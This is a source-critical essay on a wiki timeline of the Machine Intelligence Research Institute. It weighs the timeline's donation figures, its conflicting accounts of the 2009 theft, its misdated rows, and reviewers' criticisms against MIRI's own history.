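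On May 13, 2021, MIRI announced two gifts totaling almost $20 million. An anonymous donor gave $15,592,829 in MKR, an Ethereum-based cryptocurrency, and Buterin gave 1,050 units of Ethereum worth $4,378,159. The anonymous gift was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI up to then. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the rest from 2025, so the money supported MIRI through its search for a new strategy and its change of direction in 2023.

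For the largest named donors, the rows compare with MIRI's lifetime totals as follows:

| Donor | Sum of the timeline's rows | MIRI's total, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $14,066,250 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,142,129 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $823,000, plus part of the 2010–2011 match | $1,631,447 |
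| Thiel Foundation | $100,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $900,000 | $1,101,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | $788,994 |
| Jed McCaleb | $540,000 | $773,137 |

The table is nearly complete for Buterin and Open Philanthropy. It is least complete for Thiel, who gave mostly before 2016, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was not on MIRI's list in November 2021.

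### Spending and reserves since 2021

The last Financial row, from December 2021, records MIRI's offer to pay $200,000 for a dataset of stories annotated with thoughts and another $1 million to expand it. MIRI's fundraising posts give the main figures for later years, but not a full breakdown by year.

MIRI (2025) put its yearly spending in 2019–2024 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million. Spending peaked in 2020, when MIRI had the most staff, and was lowest in 2022, after it had scaled back. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. MIRI (2024) had projected reserves of $16 million for the end of 2024, and a year later it expected to have $10 million left before any new donations. Going by these figures, MIRI took in about $1 million in 2025 before its December appeal.

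MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. That left it $6 million short of its reserve target, so in December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy.

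MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The post gives two totals, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, but only the first equals the sum of those amounts. Returning donors supplied 62% of the direct donations, so at least some of MIRI's old supporters accepted the new strategy. MIRI called the fundraiser its largest ever, but that depends on counting the matching money, because the direct donations were well below the $2.5 million in the timeline's row for 2017.

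Two gifts in early 2026 mattered more. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the fundraising goal, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI wrote that these gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. At the budgeted rate of spending, the reserves would last about three years. The anonymous donor is probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists as having given in 2026. Moskovitz is on neither of MIRI's donor lists, and MIRI can't have included his gift under Open Philanthropy, because that total has risen by only $1.2 million since 2021.

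## Checking a row and judging what is missing

### What the footnotes can prove

About 80 of the timeline's 266 footnotes lead to MIRI's own website, under its present or former name. MIRI is the source for a larger share of the rows, because one of these footnotes supports 25 rows on research workshops. Some of the other footnotes are less independent than they look. The table's account of the Singularity Summits' part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute relies on a forum comment by Carl Shulman, who had been a fellow of the Singularity Institute in 2009. The big picture section credits Muehlhauser with "significantly turning MIRI around", citing a post by his successor, a comment by Muehlhauser himself and a comment by a pseudonymous reader.

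MIRI's posts and newsletters are good evidence of what MIRI announced and when. They are weaker evidence of how important or successful a project was, although MIRI reports some failures in them.

The Form 990 returns are better for yearly totals and officers' titles, but they too are MIRI's own statements, and they contain mistakes. In *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post named after the institute's old initials, Brandon Reinhart examined the returns for 2002–2009 as an outsider deciding whether to donate. One return gave the balance at the start of 2006 as $95,105, but he expected $165,284 based on the year before. Later returns had the figures he expected, so he concluded that no money was missing. Yudkowsky told Reinhart that his own 2009 pay looked too high because the payroll company had paid him a month of his 2010 salary early.

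An archived copy of a web page shows that the page existed on the day it was archived, but not when it first went up. The rows on web addresses are appropriately hedged, with phrases such as "at least during this period". The row on The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that MIRI maintained, gives only an approximate date for the site's appearance, "around" October 2009, because the first archived copy dates from October 5.

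For the early years, the best evidence is often a message to SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligent AI that started in February 2000. Each message has a date and shows what its author thought at the time. In April 2003, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. In the row for this message, the timeline's author adds that the book "presumably became the Sequences", Yudkowsky's later series of blog posts. The word "presumably" marks this as an inference.

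Forum comments cover matters that MIRI did not put on its blog, but commenters often wrote from memory. Press articles give an outside view, though some were published before the events they cover. For example, the row for the 2008 Summit cites only the conference programme and a newspaper article from two days before the event.

The hardest source to check is a May 2022 personal communication from Amy Willey Labenz, MIRI's former chief operating officer. Four rows cite it, and three of them have no other source for their claims about her, including the claim that she uncovered an embezzlement while she was an intern.

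A few rows have no footnote. According to one of them, the 2009 edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, which is easy to check in the book.

### The theft discovered in 2009

Two Financial rows cover the embezzlement, and they differ on who was responsible. One quotes the tax return for 2009, which reports "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and dates the discovery to November. The other gives the amount as $118,803 and attributes the theft to two former employees. Their footnotes lead to further versions, including two by Muehlhauser, one in a comment in May 2012 and the other that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), his answer to Karnofsky's criticism.

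| Source | Amount | Date | Who |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police column in a local newspaper, December 2009 | $51,000 | Arrest on December 10, 2009 | One person |
| Tax return for 2009 | $118,803 | Discovered in November 2009 | "A contractor" |
| Muehlhauser's comment, May 2012 | $118,000 | "In 2010" | Not stated |
| Muehlhauser's reply, July 2012 | $118,000 | 2009 | Two former employees |

The year is the easiest point to settle. Muehlhauser wrote "2010" in his comment, but that must be a slip, because the police made an arrest in December 2009 and he wrote 2009 two months after the comment.

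The two amounts probably come from different stages of the case. The newspaper reported its figure within weeks of the discovery. The institute may have found more losses afterwards, or the $51,000 may have been one person's part of the total. The sources don't show which. The higher figure is better for a timeline, but it comes from the institute itself. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a staff member wrote that an outside accountant prepared the tax returns, but the books were not yet in good enough order for an audit.

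Muehlhauser's July account is the strongest source for the number of people, because by then the institute had won "stipulated" judgments against both of them, meaning that the parties had agreed to the terms. Whether the two were employees or contractors remains unclear. A wrong label in either source or a change in one person's status would explain the difference.

One row could replace the two. It would include November 2009 as the date of discovery, $118,803 as the reported loss, and the judgments the institute won against two people in 2012. It could also mention that the judgments required them to repay everything, but that the institute had recovered only several thousand dollars by July 2012. The outcome now appears only in the footnotes. Readers can download the tax return from ProPublica's page of MIRI's tax filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, to check its wording.

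The table has these rows only because the institute disclosed the theft. A commenter who took part in the decision wrote that the board expected donors to punish the institute for reporting it, but reported it anyway. Another commenter knew of a charity that kept a larger theft secret. A timeline of that charity would have no such row, so these rows are not a sign that MIRI was unusually badly run.

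### Dates that disagree with their own footnotes

MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered money for annotated stories, with the aim of making language models easier to understand by training them to write out their thinking. The table has three rows for the announcement. The first is dated November 29, 2021, and cites the announcement post. The second, under December 2021, gives the sums of money and cites MIRI's newsletter. The third dates the same post to April 25, 2022, but its footnote says April 25, 2023.

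A reader can tell from the page itself that both April dates are wrong. The footnote to the first row has a retrieval date of December 2, 2021, so the post was online by then, and the row on the project's closure in May 2024 also gives November 2021 as the start. An editor should delete the April row and move the sums into the November one, along with a sentence on the closure.

Four other rows also have dates that differ from the dates in their footnotes:

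| Event | Date of the row | Date in the footnote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible Thoughts announcement, third row | April 25, 2022 | April 25, 2023 |
| Change of MIRI's leaders | April 2023 | October 10, 2023 |
| Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky | June 19, 2023 | August 10, 2023 |
| MIRI's strategy update for 2024 | January 14, 2024 | May 14, 2024 |
| Rob Bensinger's post on "situational awareness" | June 7, 2024 | May 15, 2023 |

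Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" in response to Yudkowsky's pessimism. Both footnotes to that row have the August date, so nothing on the page supports the row's date of June 19, 2023. Only the year may be wrong, since the post seems to answer "AGI Ruin", which Yudkowsky published two weeks before June 19, 2022. The post itself is a better source for the date.

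The row on MIRI's leaders may have the right month even though the announcement is dated October 10, because an organisation can announce a change months after making it. MIRI's tax returns confirm the year for two of the people in the row. According to ProPublica, Bourgon was chief operating officer on the 2022 return and chief executive on the 2023 return, where Yudkowsky also first appears as chair. But Soares, who "transitions to President" in the same row, already had that title on the 2021 and 2022 returns, so his change of title seems to have come before Bourgon's promotion.

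All five mismatches are in a group of 15 rows with footnotes retrieved in September 2024. Hith, the contributor whose additions Naik reviewed that month, probably wrote these rows. The only other rows on events after November 2021 cover Yudkowsky's podcast interview and his *Time* article. Their footnotes were retrieved in April and May 2024, and their event dates match their sources.

Mismatches are much rarer in the older rows and usually harmless. The row for "Logical Induction" is dated September 12, 2016, but one of its footnotes is dated March 2017. The row is right, because another footnote links to an October 2016 blog post that already discusses the paper. The older rows also contain more expressions of doubt. One includes the remark that "it's not clear" whether Michael Anissimov left the institute and came back before 2009 or only changed jobs. The September 2024 rows contain no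 such remarks, even where their details are wrong, as in the row on the 2024 strategy update. A reader with limited time should check the September 2024 rows first.

### Why counting rows misleads

The wiki's editors do not promise a representative sample of events, and counting rows in the MIRI table can mislead in several ways. For example, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality held eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists in 2018, but the table's only workshop row for that year is about the first of them. Because 2016 has ten workshop rows, the number of workshops seems to collapse. Another row covers 75 interviews from 2013 and 2014.

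The number of events listed for a year also depends on how thoroughly the editors have searched. A July 6, 2017 note on the page lists 2007 as having only one event. The table now has seven rows for 2007, three of which cite a list of milestones in *SIAI* that Reinhart himself called incomplete.

Some counts are still reasonable. *Representativeness of events in timelines* makes an exception for timelines that cover every relevant event, such as Timelines Wiki's list of Carl Shulman's publications. By the same reasoning, a reader can count the seven Summits, or the research workshops on MIRI's list up to April 2017. Counting MIRI's publications this way would be a mistake, because the page's to-do list still includes working out how to cover them.

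Comparing MIRI's table with another organisation's is riskier still. Authors differ in what they include, and an organisation that publishes more can end up with fewer publications in its timeline. The wiki covers the major publications of the Niskanen Center, a think tank that had produced only a handful. At first it omitted the major publications of the Ludwig von Mises Institute, which had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles, because the timeline's author had no clear way to choose among them.

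The Google Scholar table misses papers that used MIRI's old name. It also has 28 results for 2001–2012, before MIRI took its present name. Some of these may be older papers that MIRI reissued under the new name, or papers with the wrong year in Google's index. A second search for the old name would give a better measure of early attention. The later figures are more useful, and show that mentions levelled off at 127 to 138 a year from 2017 to 2020.

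### Naik's reviews

Naik's two reviews from late 2024 are the most detailed criticism of the timeline so far. He asked for inclusion criteria and suggested that the editors start from the rules they already follow in practice and the wiki's general guidance.

Vipul Naik also thought that many rows read like ChatGPT output, with a "triumphalist PR tone" in which things keep getting better. He didn't name examples, but the row for May 2024 fits the description. It describes MIRI's comments to three public bodies as "proactive engagement" that "highlights MIRI's strategic involvement in shaping international AI governance". Naik considered this mostly a problem of tone. The row on the 2024 strategy update suggests that it can be more serious, because pleasant general language replaced what MIRI had decided.

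Some of his criticism applies to the older rows. The row for February 2011 covers a conversation between Karnofsky and MIRI's staff, and its only detail is a "Persistent Problems Group" that would summarise research on subjects such as nutrition. Naik suspected that the author chose this detail because it came first in the institute's answer. The notes by Karnofsky (2011) begin with the group and describe it as an idea that Michael Vassar was working on. The row's claim that the conversation "reveals the existence" of such a group goes further than the notes.

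Naik wanted more of the rows to include how a project turned out, as the wiki's own guidance also recommends. For example, three rows follow MIRI's discussion of leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, up to its decision in July 2021 to stay for the time being. Naik had the impression that MIRI later closed its offices and let its staff work remotely, but he wasn't sure that any public source confirmed this.

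The most important gap he identified is that the timeline does not explain why MIRI changed direction in 2023. It never mentions ChatGPT, and he thought the changes ChatGPT set off had influenced the decision. MIRI gives the same explanation in the short history on its website, where it connects its shift to public communication with the wider discussion of extinction risk that followed ChatGPT's success. An editor could therefore add the explanation and cite a primary source. The explanation would be incomplete without the fact that MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about their research since 2020.

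Naik proposed two tables for the big picture. One would have a row for each leader, from Emerson to Bourgon, with what they inherited, what they did differently and what they left behind. The other would cover changes that don't coincide with anyone's tenure, such as the rise of the rationalist community. The two tables would remove most of the overlap between the periods. For the summary by year, he suggested highlighting the influx of cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy money for 2017 and the nondisclosure policy for 2018.

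He was less sure how to show whether MIRI's influence had declined. The table has four rows labelled "Influence", all from 2009–2015, but later rows could just as easily lack the label because the labelling was inconsistent. Naik suggested a table of what Larks, who published annual reviews of AI safety research and charities, wrote about MIRI each year. This would at least show how one person judged MIRI over several years. But the reviews cover only 2015–2021, so they can't show whether MIRI gained or lost influence when it turned to policy and the public. The levelling-off in Google Scholar can't show this either, because MIRI stopped disclosing most of its research in 2018 and academic papers are a poor measure of political influence.

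### MIRI's own history beside the timeline

The short history on MIRI's website is useful for checking the timeline, especially on the founding. MIRI now says that its founders set it up to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. The timeline's founding row lists a more cautious aim, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", as the mission "at the time".

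The source of that row is the tax return for 2000, which the institute can't have completed before the end of that year. By the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was publishing "Creating Friendly AI", so the word "Friendly" may reflect what he thought by then. MIRI's current account is also believable because it doesn't flatter the founders. A good starting point for what they said in the first months is the archived copy of the institute's website from September 14, 2000, which the timeline cites.

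MIRI's written history explains the organisation's changes of direction better than the timeline does, and continues to 2025. It also mentions MIRIx, a programme that funded groups around the world to run their own workshops. The timeline has no row for MIRIx.

But it leaves out most of what an outsider might ask about. It doesn't mention the theft, Karnofsky's criticism, MIRI's donors or any executive director before Soares, who appears only as co-author of the 2025 book. It also omits two projects that fit badly with its statement that most of MIRI's research turned to alignment in 2000–2003. The first, Flare, was a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. The second was OpenCog, an AI project that the institute helped to start in 2008. The timeline's rows on OpenCog cite an older MIRI page called "Our History", so MIRI seems to have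 covered the project in an earlier account of its history. For questions about the early years, archived versions of MIRI's pages are worth checking as well as the current ones.

Others have cited the timeline mainly as further reading. The EA Forum lists it in the bibliography of its MIRI entry, where an editor changed the author from Rice alone to Rice "et al.". The personal bibliography that dates the Timelines Wiki page to June 30, 2017 repeats the page's opening sentences as an abstract. Neither listing is evidence that anyone checked the rows.
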